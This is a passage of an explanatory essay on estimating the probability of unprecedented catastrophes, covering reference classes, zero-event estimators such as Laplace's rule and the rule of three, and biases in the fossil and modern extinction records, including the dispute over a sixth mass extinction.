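# Estimating the probability of unprecedented catastrophes from sparse and biased records

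## How a probability is estimated for something that has never happened

Risk analysts sometimes need a probability for an event that nobody has recorded, such as human extinction or a disaster caused by advanced artificial intelligence. They usually estimate a risk by counting how often the event has happened, but here the count is zero. Instead, they use the frequencies of similar events, reason from how long the event has failed to occur, or ask experts for a judgement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best way of making them.

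A motor insurer can easily estimate how likely a new customer is to crash by looking up the records of thousands of similar drivers, such as those in the same city or of the same age. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency of an outcome is used to estimate the probability of that outcome in a new case. The frequency, here the number of crashes per hundred drivers per year, is the base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the insurer's estimate might vary by 20% or so with the choice of records, which is accurate enough for the business. Human extinction has no past cases to look up, and the data scientist Stern (2023) notes in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* that it could happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude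 that extinction through AI has no usable reference class, but other analysts try to find one.

### The reference class problem

Even with plenty of records, the choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Any event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be common in one and rare in another. The logician John Venn described this problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later gave the best-known advice for handling it, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. A life insurer who requires past customers to match the new one in every respect will find none, so someone has to decide which differences to allow.

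A puzzle about a rodeo shows a limit of Reichenbach's rule. Hundreds of people attended, and almost none of them paid. But nine of the ten Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he paid is close to zero if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 90% if he is treated as a Scout, and 67% if he is treated as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule eliminates the crowd, because both smaller groups lie inside it. The rule doesn't determine whether to use the Scouts or the Canadians, because neither group contains the other, and Alfred is the only person in both.

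The axioms of probability theory don't solve the reference class problem. They govern how probabilities combine, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they leave the starting values open except for certainties and impossibilities. Changing the definition of probability doesn't help much either. Frequentists define a probability as a long-run frequency, so they plainly face the problem. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which starts from a "prior" (the belief held before the evidence comes in) and changes as evidence arrives. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the Bayesian view and of the other main interpretations face the same problem, and that the versions that avoid it give too little guidance to be useful. His partial remedy is to treat every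 probability as conditional. "The probability of extinction, given that humans are a typical mammal species" may then have a definite value where "the probability of extinction" has none. This still leaves the practical question of which condition to reason from.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability depends on a decision about which features of a situation to keep. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, presumably based on statistics for women with a particular gene mutation, but different doctors might have used different categories. Höltgen considers such numbers useful when they are calibrated, meaning that over a set of predictions the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Of 100 events forecast at 0.6, about 60 should happen. An insurer can check calibration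 every year, and when two pricing tables disagree about young drivers, the next year's claims will usually show which is worse. A single forecast of human extinction can't be checked this way, so a badly chosen category can go uncorrected.

Estimates for an unprecedented event can differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses sets off a pandemic. Both multiply the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it escapes containment, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

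### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters who start from a reference class take what psychologists call the outside view. The inside view starts from the particulars of the case, such as the plan, the people and how things might go right or wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traced the distinction to a committee that set out in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year's work, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the committee's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the committee slightly below average.

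Fox had known all this when he wrote down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke. He defends the method on the general ground that the base rate gives forecasters a baseline, which they then adjust for what is special about the case. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, described a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

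That finding weakens any claim that a new danger can't be compared with anything before it. But Kahneman's argument assumes a properly chosen reference class, and Fox could name other curriculum teams to compare with his own. When a danger has no close comparisons, the outside view has to rely on distant ones, such as other species or earlier technologies, and the adjustment from the baseline may matter more than the baseline.

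### Zero events in n trials

Suppose the analyst has chosen a reference class, and the outcome has never occurred in it. For example, a surgeon has performed *n* operations of some kind without a death. The observed frequency of death is zero, but this does not show that the operation is free of risk. Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate that risk.

The oldest method is the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has not happened in any of *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. The derivation assumes that, before the first trial, every value of the unknown probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The Jeffreys prior instead gives more weight to values near 0 and near 1, which changes the estimate to 0.5/(*n* + 1).

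Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both use an updating formula that Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) set out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* events in *n* real trials, the estimate becomes (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5. With 20 events in 100 trials, the estimates are 20.6% and 20.3%, so the choice hardly matters. With no events in 100 trials, the numerator is just *a*, and Laplace's estimate is about twice the Jeffreys estimate.

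The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on an event's probability rather than a best estimate. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher *p*, a record with no events would have been less than 5% likely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use the rule to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials.

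For a hundred trials without an event, the three calculations come out as follows.

| Method | Formula | Result for *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/(*n* + 2) | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 0.50% |
| Rule of three (95% upper bound) | 3/*n* | 3% |

Statisticians do not agree on which prior should be the default. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour Laplace's. Winkler and colleagues object to any prior symmetrical around 50%, including Laplace's, because it puts half its weight on values above 50%, which is absurd for a rare event. Their example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. Doctors give a new one to 167 patients and see no reaction. Laplace's rule still puts the new agent's risk at 0.59%, about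 four times that of the old one. A prior centred on the old agent's known risk yields 0.022%. This approach seems right for drugs, where an older product supplies the prior, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no such predecessor, so its prior has to come from argument.

A deliberately high estimate is not a safe substitute for a best estimate, because it can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after some 13,000 correct negatives. When the test's false-positive rate was set high, using the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the paper's best estimate of that rate, which was lower, the chance was 5.3%.

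When the record is a stretch of time instead of a series of separate trials, the estimate depends on how the time is divided. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Finer divisions bring the answer down towards 50%. The seismologists have the same data, but assuming complete ignorance about a decade is different from assuming it about a year. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not depend on the unit of time. After *T* years without an event, the chance of another *t* years without one is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). They warn that this will overstate the risk when the record is short and there is good reason to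 think the event is rare.

### Rates over time

It is often simpler to work with a rate from the start. The hazard rate, written μ, is the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval Δ*t* the chance of escaping it is about 1 − μΔ*t*. Multiplying many such intervals together gives the chance of surviving a longer time *t*, if μ stays constant:

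P(survival to *t*) = exp(−μ*t*)

At a hazard rate of 0.1% per year, the chance of getting through a century is 90.5%, and of getting through a thousand years, 36.8%.

The formula can also be used to limit μ, given a record of *T* years without the event. The likelihood of each candidate μ is exp(−μ*T*), the probability of such a record if the rate were μ. Setting this to 5% gives μ ≈ 3/*T*, which is the rule of three with years in place of trials. Researchers use this step to derive a limit on natural extinction risk from humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival. The method depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate, so it can limit the risk from dangers that were present throughout the record but provides almost no information about one invented last year.

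Risk per year also differs from risk per event. If an airline has a one-in-five-million chance of a crash on each flight and runs 50,000 flights a year, its annual risk is about 1%. In general, the probability of at least one success in *N* independent attempts, each with probability ε, is 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) uses this formula for the origin of life. When *N*ε is small, the result is close to *N*ε, but the approximation fails for larger values. A hundred attempts at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one success, not 100%. An estimate of how often a crisis turns into a catastrophe is therefore of little use for estimating the risk over the coming century without an estimate of how often such crises occur.

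### Which outcome the number refers to

Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord's widely quoted estimate of 1 in 6 for the next century is for existential catastrophe, though the headline of Stern's article applies it to extinction. AI "doom" is a looser term. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard way to calculate its probability.

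Two forecasters can report 1% and 10% without disagreeing if one means extinction by 2050 and the other means any existential catastrophe by 2100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly calls for a probability of extinction to be reported with its time horizon, its endpoint and its assumptions about how people deploy the technology.

### Faults in the record

So far the arithmetic has taken the record at face value. Records of rare disasters can mislead in several ways, and the remedies differ.

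A record can be incomplete because nobody noticed, assessed or preserved some events. Police files, for example, omit burglaries that victims never report. *Missing data as data* notes that if 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none report a burglary, the city probably has few, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients and for how long. An analyst who can estimate the share of events that are missing can scale up the count. The starting date can also distort the count, because a list of pandemics that begins with the first one on record is guaranteed to contain at least one. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving that first event out.

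Survivorship bias arises when only the cases that lasted are available for study. Anyone who judged textbook projects by the books on a school's shelves would find a success rate of 100%, because the 40% that Fox remembered being abandoned left no books there. Counting the books more carefully would not reveal those failures, but evidence of them can still turn up in archives or in the recollections of people who were there.

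In an observation selection effect, the observer is also the survivor. A driver's diary may list dents and broken bones, but never the crash that killed the driver, however reckless the driving. An insurer can correct for this by consulting the death records of other drivers. Humanity has no such records of its own extinction, because nobody would have been left to write them. Brewer and colleagues describe the same restriction on a larger scale, noting that people can observe the universe only from a place where intelligent life has already arisen. Researchers disagree about whether this makes survivors underestimate their risks, an alleged distortion called the anthropic shadow.

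## The five mass extinctions and the gaps in the fossil record

The fossil record is by far the longest record of catastrophes, covering about 540 million years in useful detail. Extinct species leave fossils too, so survivorship bias distorts it less than it distorts human history. Its main fault is that it is incomplete. Most species left no fossils, and palaeontologists often can't date when the rest disappeared to within a few hundred thousand years.

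About 99% of the estimated four billion species that have evolved on Earth are extinct, according to Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011) in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* New species usually make up for the losses. The background extinction rate is the average rate at which species go extinct outside mass extinctions and without human influence. Barnosky and colleagues list five mass extinctions in the strict palaeontological sense, meaning losses of more than about 75% of species in a geologically short interval, typically under two million years.

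| Event | Ended (million years ago) | Genera lost | Species lost | Estimates of duration | Main proposed causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordovician | 443 | 57% | 86% | 1.9 to 3.3 million years | Ice ages, changing sea levels |
| Devonian | 359 | 35% | 75% | 2 to 29 million years | Cooling, loss of oxygen in the sea |
| Permian | 251 | 56% | 96% | 160,000 to 2.8 million years | Siberian volcanism, warming |
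| Triassic | 200 | 47% | 80% | 600,000 to 8.3 million years | Atlantic volcanism, warming |
| Cretaceous | 65 | 40% | 76% | Under a year to 2.5 million years | Asteroid impact in Yucatán |

More recent work dates the Permian extinction to 252 million years ago and the Cretaceous extinction, which killed all the dinosaurs except birds, to 66 million years ago.

The count of five mass extinctions depends partly on the definition. In the Devonian and Triassic events, diversity fell partly because fewer new species appeared. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* (Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the other three stand out on the size of their losses alone, while one survey of marine genera found at least 18 intervals that could qualify. The base rate is therefore one mass extinction per 180 million years if three events are counted, one per 108 million if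 five are, or one per 30 million if 18 are. The rate based on five events is about one in a million per century.

### From genera to species

Palaeontologists mostly count genera, the rank above species. Lions and tigers, for example, are two species of the genus *Panthera*. Fragments of shell or bone often identify a genus but not a species, so researchers take the ratio of species to genera in well-known groups and apply it to other groups. The 75% threshold depends on this method.

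A genus survives as long as one of its species does, so a crisis usually kills a larger share of species than of genera. Suppose every genus has three species and each species independently has an 80% chance of dying. The chance that a whole genus dies is 0.8³, or 51%. Under these assumptions, an analyst who observes a 51% loss of genera can infer an 80% loss of species. But related species tend to share weaknesses. If the species in each genus always survived or died together, a 51% loss of genera would mean only a 51% loss of species.

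The estimates in the table are sensitive to such assumptions. The Ordovician and Permian events killed almost the same share of genera, yet an estimated 14% of species survived the Ordovician event and only 4% survived the Permian. In 2016 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley corrected for the tendency of extinctions to cluster among related species, separated the end-Permian event from an earlier Permian extinction, and estimated that the later one killed about 81% of marine species. By that estimate, about 19% survived rather than 4%.

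### Which way the gaps push the estimates

Fossils form mainly from shells, bones and other hard parts, in places where sediment builds up, such as coastal seas, river valleys and lake basins. Soft-bodied animals seldom leave fossils, and the record covers uplands and the tropics poorly. The number of extinctions known from fossils is therefore far below the true number.

Species missing from the fossil record affect the estimated percentage lost only if they died out in a different proportion from the recorded species. In ordinary times, species with small ranges and small populations die out most often and are also the least likely to leave fossils. Their absence probably makes the estimated background extinction rate too low, which exaggerates the contrast with today's rate.

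Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of living species of four-limbed vertebrates have little chance of fossilising where they live, and that a future palaeontologist working only from fossils would understate the current losses by 66 to 98%. One remedy is to leave out the modern species that a fossil collector would miss. For one of their comparisons, Barnosky and colleagues excluded species with very small ranges and all bats. Bats make up about 20% of modern mammal species but only 2.5% of fossil ones.

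Timing errors have a clearer direction. A species almost always outlives its last known fossil, because its final members are unlikely to be both fossilised and collected. This makes sudden extinctions look gradual, which lengthens their apparent duration and lowers their apparent rate. The bias is called the Signor-Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. For example, an impact might kill three species on the same day that had left fossils about every 1,000, 50,000 and 500,000 years respectively. On average, their last fossils would predate the impact by about those intervals, so the disaster would look like a decline lasting half a million years.

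Gaps in the rock can make a slow decline look sudden. If a million years of sediment is missing, every species that died out during that time has its last fossil below the gap. Some species also disappear from the record because they became rare or their habitat stopped leaving deposits, and reappear millions of years later. Palaeontologists call these Lazarus taxa, and they inflate the count of extinctions until someone finds the later fossils.

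Living species introduce survivorship bias into the fossil record. If a genus has one fossil from 30 million years ago and living members today, it must have existed throughout, so palaeontologists count it in every interval in between. They can count an extinct genus only from its first fossil to its last. The palaeontologist David Raup called this effect the Pull of the Recent. It makes diversity appear to rise towards the present and recent extinction rates appear low, because a living genus can't seem to vanish early. A background rate taken from the recent geological past may therefore be too low. Researchers can remove the effect by dating every genus from fossils alone, but then some genera will seem to die out shortly before the present because they lack young fossils.

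### Extending a range beyond the last fossil

David Strauss and Peter Sadler published a way to estimate how long a species may have outlived its last fossil. Suppose collectors have found it in *H* separate layers, or horizons, and that the finds are scattered at random through its lifetime. Start from the oldest find. The other *H* − 1 fall at random between that date and the extinction. If the true range is (1 + α) times as long as the observed one, each of those finds had a 1/(1 + α) chance of falling in the observed part. The chance that all of them did is (1 + α)^(−(*H* − 1)). Setting this equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the desired level of confidence, gives the extension as a share of the observed range:

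α = (1 − *C*)^(−1/(*H* − 1)) − 1

For ten horizons and 95% confidence, α is 0.05^(−1/9) − 1, or about 40%. If the ten finds span two million years, the species could have survived for up to another 790,000 years after the last find. With five horizons the extension is 111% of the observed range, and with two it is 19 times that range. For large *H*, α is close to 3/(*H* − 1), because the reasoning is the same as in the rule of three.

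The calculation assumes that a species was equally likely to leave fossils at any time during its existence. A species that declined for a long time before going extinct would have left fewer fossils near the end, so it could have died out well after the interval ends. The intervals also can't prove that an extinction was sudden. If the intervals for 20 species all include an impact layer, the impact may have killed all 20, but they may also have died out one by one beforehand.

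### Extinctions per million species-years

To compare losses from groups of different sizes over different periods, researchers use extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. This is the number of species expected to die out each year from a pool of one million. One species living for one year contributes one species-year, so

E/MSY = 1,000,000 × extinctions / (species × years)

Barnosky and colleagues count 80 mammal species lost in the past 500 years, out of 5,570. This gives a rate of 1,000,000 × 80/(5,570 × 500), or about 29 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), though researchers disagree about which living species belong in such counts.

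For the end-Permian event, Wong Hearing, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Humans could become the greatest driver of biosphere net gain*, use a loss of about 95% of species over about 60,000 years. The number of species cancels out, leaving 1,000,000 × 0.95/60,000, or about 16 E/MSY. (The paper gives it as about 15.)

Measured by E/MSY, which is a rate of loss, mammals are dying out almost twice as fast as species did in the worst extinction known, but they have lost only 1.4% of their species. If mammals kept losing 80 species every 500 years, they would reach a 75% loss after about 26,000 years, which is very quick in geological terms. Barnosky and colleagues similarly find that, at current rates, vertebrate losses would reach the level of the five mass extinctions in no more time than most of those events probably took. These projections assume that current rates continue for thousands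 of years, and nobody knows whether they will.

The end-Permian calculation also overcounts species-years, because it multiplies the initial number of species by the full 60,000 years, including years after species had died out. If diversity fell in a straight line, the average number of species alive was only 52.5% of the initial number, and the rate was 30 E/MSY. If instead every surviving species faced the same constant hazard rate μ, then exp(−60,000μ) = 0.05, which gives 50 E/MSY. Both calculations ignore any new species. The correction barely changes the modern mammal rate, because so few mammal species have gone extinct. Under the definition of E/MSY, the modern mammal rate is therefore roughly equal to the end-Permian rate, or below it.

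### Why short intervals produce high rates

The measured extinction rate depends on the length of the period it is measured over, even when the underlying risk is constant. The average rate for fossil mammals in Barnosky and colleagues' data is about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). At that rate, a pool of 5,570 species would lose one species roughly every hundred years. Someone who measured the rate one year at a time would usually get zero, but about once a century would get 180 E/MSY. Over a million years, the average would be about 1.8. Real extinctions also cluster, which makes short-term rates vary even more.

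Barnosky and colleagues examined this effect by plotting more than 4,600 extinction rates for mammals, measured over intervals from one year to 25 million years. The long fossil intervals came from North America, and the more recent data from the whole world. In intervals shorter than a thousand years, the most common rate was zero. But the maximum rate for the past thousand years rose from 24 extinctions per million species-years when measured over 1,000 years to 693 when measured over a single year, which corresponds to only about four species dying out in that year.

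A high rate over a few decades is thus poor evidence of a crisis on its own. The average rates that Barnosky and colleagues calculated are better evidence, because shorter intervals should raise the maximum rate but not the average if the underlying rate is constant. Over intervals of less than 50 years, the recent averages were above 5 E/MSY and reached 23. The highest rate during the widespread loss of large mammals near the end of the last ice age was only about 9.

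They also asked how often a 500-year interval as bad as the last one could have occurred. A million years contains 2,000 intervals of that length. If 126 of them (6.3%) had the modern rate and the rest had no extinctions, the average would already equal the background estimate of 1.8 E/MSY. With a lower published estimate, equivalent to 0.4 E/MSY, the limit falls to 28 intervals (1.4%). This calculation shows that the present can't be typical, but it is weaker evidence that the present is unprecedented, because one interval in 16 would be fairly common. The limit is very generous, though, since it assumes no extinctions in any other interval.

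The method tended to overstate the fossil average and understate the modern one, so the finding that mammals are dying out faster than normal seems secure. The size of the increase is much harder to estimate, because the fossil data have a gap between about 50,000 and one million years, where researchers can't date extinctions well enough, and because the normal range of variation over a few centuries is uncertain.

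To project future extinctions, Barnosky and colleagues used the categories of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which classifies species by their risk of extinction. "Threatened" species are those listed as critically endangered, endangered or vulnerable. If all threatened mammals died out, even over a thousand years, the extinction rate would far exceed any reasonable limit for natural variation. The same would be true if only the critically endangered mammals died out. The researchers then calculated how long it would take to lose 75% of species if the initial pace of loss continued.

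| Initial losses | Amphibians | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All threatened species in 100 years | 242 | 334 | 537 |
| All threatened species in 500 years | 1,209 | 1,672 | 2,683 |
| Only critically endangered species in 100 years | 890 | 1,519 | 2,265 |
| Only critically endangered species in 500 years | 4,452 | 7,593 | 11,326 |

The results range from about 250 to 11,000 years, mostly because the scenarios make different assumptions about which species die out and how soon. All the scenarios also assume that extinctions continue at the same pace after the species now at risk are gone. Hatfield and colleagues object that this would require new threats or collapsing ecosystems to endanger many other species. Nearly all the projections they reviewed predict many more extinctions, but none reaches a 75% loss of species under known threats. The table therefore shows what would happen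 if the pace continued and isn't a forecast.

### The last 66 million years

Hatfield and colleagues asked when extinctions last occurred on today's scale, rather than comparing the present with the five largest events. They focused on the time since the Cretaceous impact, when animals and ecosystems were most like modern ones. They began the human period about 130,000 years ago to include the loss of large land animals and the later extinctions on islands. A count that begins in 1500 leaves out most of the large animals and all the earlier island losses.

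A database of mammals from the past 130,000 years lists 1,400 genera, of which 1,245 still live in the wild, a loss of 11%. Among mammals heavier than about 45 kg, the loss is 43%. An estimated 12% of bird species have gone extinct, most of them on islands.

Of the extinctions in the last 66 million years, those around the Eocene-Oligocene transition, a period of global cooling about 34 million years ago, come closest to the five mass extinctions. One estimate puts the loss of marine genera in the late Eocene at 16%, compared with about 8% in intervals of those 66 million years without an extinction peak. On land, western Europe's native artiodactyls, the group of hoofed mammals that includes pigs and deer, lost 62% of their genera over about a million years. A burst of warming 56 million years ago killed off between 33% and 65% of the species in one group of shelled seabed organisms, but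 few land plants or mammals seem to have died out.

Hatfield and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinctions fall far short of the Cretaceous event but have probably exceeded most later ones, with the Eocene-Oligocene transition as the possible exception. They are right to hedge, because the figures cover different groups. The 16% refers to a broad range of sea creatures, the 11% to mammals, and the artiodactyl figure to one group on one continent. The ranking by magnitude can also differ from the ranking by rate. Spread over 130,000 years, the mammal losses amount to 0.85 extinctions per million genus-years, against 0.62 for the artiodactyls. Allowing for the shrinking number of survivors changes these figures to 0.90 and 0.97, so the rates are about the same even though the artiodactyls lost almost six times the proportion of genera.

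Poor dating can produce much larger errors. Hatfield and colleagues note that extinctions lasting 100,000 years or less tend to look longer than they were, because their rates are averaged with those of the quiet periods around them. If the late Triassic extinctions took 50,000 years instead of seven million, published rates for them may be about a hundred times too low.

### Humans in a ranking of 31 episodes

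The most ambitious study so far, an April 2026 preprint by Wong Hearing and colleagues, compares humans with 30 past episodes of global change to life on Earth. The version since published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* has 31, as Lenz (2026) reports in *Nur der Dinosaurier-Asteroid zerstörte die Natur schneller als der Mensch*. Of the preprint's 30 episodes, 25 were short-lived disruptions, such as volcanic eruptions and impacts, that lasted 800,000 years on average. The other five, such as the spread of land plants, took tens or hundreds of millions of years and eventually enriched life.

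The team relied on published estimates of the change in species, genera, biomass (the total mass of living things) and productivity (the amount of new growth) during each episode. It divided each percentage change by the episode's duration to get a rate per million years. Humans have the second-highest rate of loss, after the Cretaceous impact. In a conference abstract, *Humans are the second fastest driver of biosphere degradation in Earth history*, Wong Hearing and Williams (2026) write more broadly that recent rates of loss match or exceed those of almost all past mass extinctions. In the full paper, the team also cautions that no past episode is directly comparable with the present.

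How far the current rate of loss exceeds the end-Permian rate depends on what is measured. The preprint cites a current extinction rate above 100 E/MSY, which equals 10,000% per million years. That is about six times the end-Permian rate of species loss, which was about 1,600% per million years. The preprint also cites a fall of about 60% in the biomass of wild land mammals since 1850. Over the roughly 200 years that the preprint assigns to human disruption, that fall is equivalent to 300,000% per million years, or almost 190 times the end-Permian rate. This second ratio compares the mass of one group of animals with the number of species of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of which crisis was faster.

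The durations are even less certain than the losses. The Cretaceous event ranks first because the ranking uses only the few decades when the impact had its greatest effect, a duration estimated from climate models. A loss of 76% in 25 years is a rate of about 30,000 E/MSY. The same loss over 2.5 million years, the longest duration that Barnosky and colleagues list, is a rate of about 0.3 E/MSY. Fossils alone aren't enough to determine which rate is right, partly because of the Signor-Lipps effect. The short duration is based on good physical and geological evidence about the impact.

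Globaia's *Biosphere Disruptors*, an interactive presentation of the Leicester data, lets readers change the duration of each episode within its published range. If every episode takes its longest duration, humans move into first place, because the asteroid's longest duration includes the slow recovery of mammals after the impact and is far longer than the human one. If only the human period is lengthened, to include the early losses of large animals, humans drop to third and the end-Permian event takes second place. Globaia points out that lengthening the human period changes what is being measured as well as the result, since a longer period covers different extinctions.

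The uncertainty in the Permian dates is large enough to change whether the human or end-Permian extinction rate is higher. *Humans rank 2nd of 31 episodes for speed of biosphere loss* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) gives the duration used in the published paper as 60,000 years, plus or minus 48,000. By the simple calculation, the end-Permian rate could then be between 9 and 79 E/MSY. A human rate of 100 would exceed that whole range, but the mammal rate of 29 would be lower than the end-Permian rate if the Permian losses took less than about 33,000 years. With a constant hazard rate for each surviving species, even a human rate of 100 would be lower if the losses took less than about 30,000 years. Both thresholds are well within the dating uncertainty.

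The comparison also tends to rank humans high because the human period is so short. Researchers start it around 1850 because large-scale damage began then, whereas the end-Permian rate is an average over tens of thousands of years that may have included both terrible centuries and quiet ones. A fairer test would compare the past two centuries with the worst two centuries of the Permian crisis, but the dates have an error of 48,000 years, which is too large to identify those centuries.

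## Extinctions since 1500 and the dispute over a sixth mass extinction

Biologists can often date an extinction since 1500 to the decade, which is rarely possible with fossils. The record's main fault is its uneven coverage. The IUCN has assessed every known bird species but fewer than 1% of known insects for its Red List, the standard catalogue of threatened and extinct species. Working largely from this list, some researchers have concluded that a mass extinction is under way and accelerating, and others that extinctions are rare and slowing down.

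Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023) reached the more alarming conclusion in *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*. They examined about 5,400 genera of land vertebrates (mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians) and found that 73 had died out since 1500. Birds lost 44 genera, mammals 21, amphibians five and reptiles three. The losses included two whole orders of giant birds, the elephant birds of Madagascar and the moas of New Zealand.

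For comparison, they used a background rate of 0.75 genera lost per 10,000 genera per century, which Barnosky had estimated for mammals. At that rate, land vertebrates would have lost about two genera since 1500, so the actual loss was some 35 times higher. By their dates, losses also rose from six genera per century between 1500 and 1800 (18 in total) to about 25 per century between 1800 and 2022 (55 in total).

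Ceballos and Ehrlich then calculated that if every endangered genus with only one species died out by 2100, losses since 1800 would be 354 times the background level. But 370 of the 425 genera in that calculation are still alive, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that those 370 will die out.

They also write that the losses are "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". Their evidence is a few local examples. The extinction of the passenger pigeon may have helped Lyme disease spread in North America, for instance, and malaria surged in parts of Central America after frogs that eat mosquitoes declined. The malaria example involves the loss of local populations, which can happen without any genus dying out. Neither case shows how many genera a civilisation could lose before it was in danger.

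### A count across all plants and animals

Land vertebrates make up less than 2% of known species. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) extended the count to all plants and animals on the Red List. They found 102 extinct genera among the 22,760 with at least one assessed species, a loss of 0.45%.

| Group | Genera with an assessed species | Extinct genera | Share of assessed genera lost |
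|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100% | 37 | 1.6% |
| Mammals | 99% | 21 | 1.6% |
| Turtles | At least 86% | 1 | 1.04% |
| Molluscs | 10% | 13 | 0.77% |
| Arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans) | 3% | 11 | 0.32% |
| Amphibians | 100% | 1 | 0.18% |
| Lizards and snakes | 97% | 2 | 0.17% |
| Plants | 32% | 12 | 0.17% |
| Ray-finned fish | 86% | 4 | 0.08% |

The two studies report similar losses of land vertebrate genera. Wiens and Saban count 62 lost genera. Ceballos and Ehrlich had earlier counted 73, partly because they included genera that the IUCN lists only as possibly extinct. Even the higher count is only 1.3% of all land vertebrate genera. The conclusions differ mainly because Ceballos and Ehrlich compare the losses with the number expected without humans, while Wiens and Saban compare them with the number of genera that exist.

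By the wider count, 102 of 22,760 genera were lost in 500 years, which is about nine extinctions per million genus-years, or 12 times the background rate that Ceballos and Ehrlich used. Extinctions of genera can therefore be rare and still far more frequent than normal. Wiens and Saban object to comparing rates over centuries with rates over millions of years. Their objection casts doubt on the exact multiple, but much less on the increase itself, since both rates are averages.

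Counting genera also introduces a distortion. Taxonomists have divided birds into genera averaging 4.6 species and amphibians into genera averaging 14.5, so the same number of species extinctions will tend to eliminate more bird genera than amphibian genera. About 80% of the lost genera had only one species.

Of the 102 extinct genera, 76% lived only on islands, as did every family and order that died out. Most of the other genera lived in fresh water, including all four genera of fish.

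Wiens and Saban also found that extinctions were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. Extinctions per century rose from the 1500s to the 1900s, which fits the claim of acceleration, but the counts by decade fell after the first years of the twentieth century. The decline from the 1890s to the 2010s was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test starts at the peak, and even a random series usually falls after its highest point. The dates are therefore stronger evidence that extinctions have not recently accelerated than that they have steadily declined.

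A second study by Saban and Wiens, published in October 2025, counted species instead of genera. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that they analysed 912 species that died out over the past 500 years. Most were molluscs or vertebrates, and most had lived only on islands. Invasive species such as rats, pigs and goats were the most common cause of extinction on islands, while habitat loss was the main cause on continents. Extinctions among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. The study found no sign that climate change had caused more extinctions over the past 200 years, though Wiens cautioned that this doesn't mean it will be harmless in future.

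### From 200 snails to two million species

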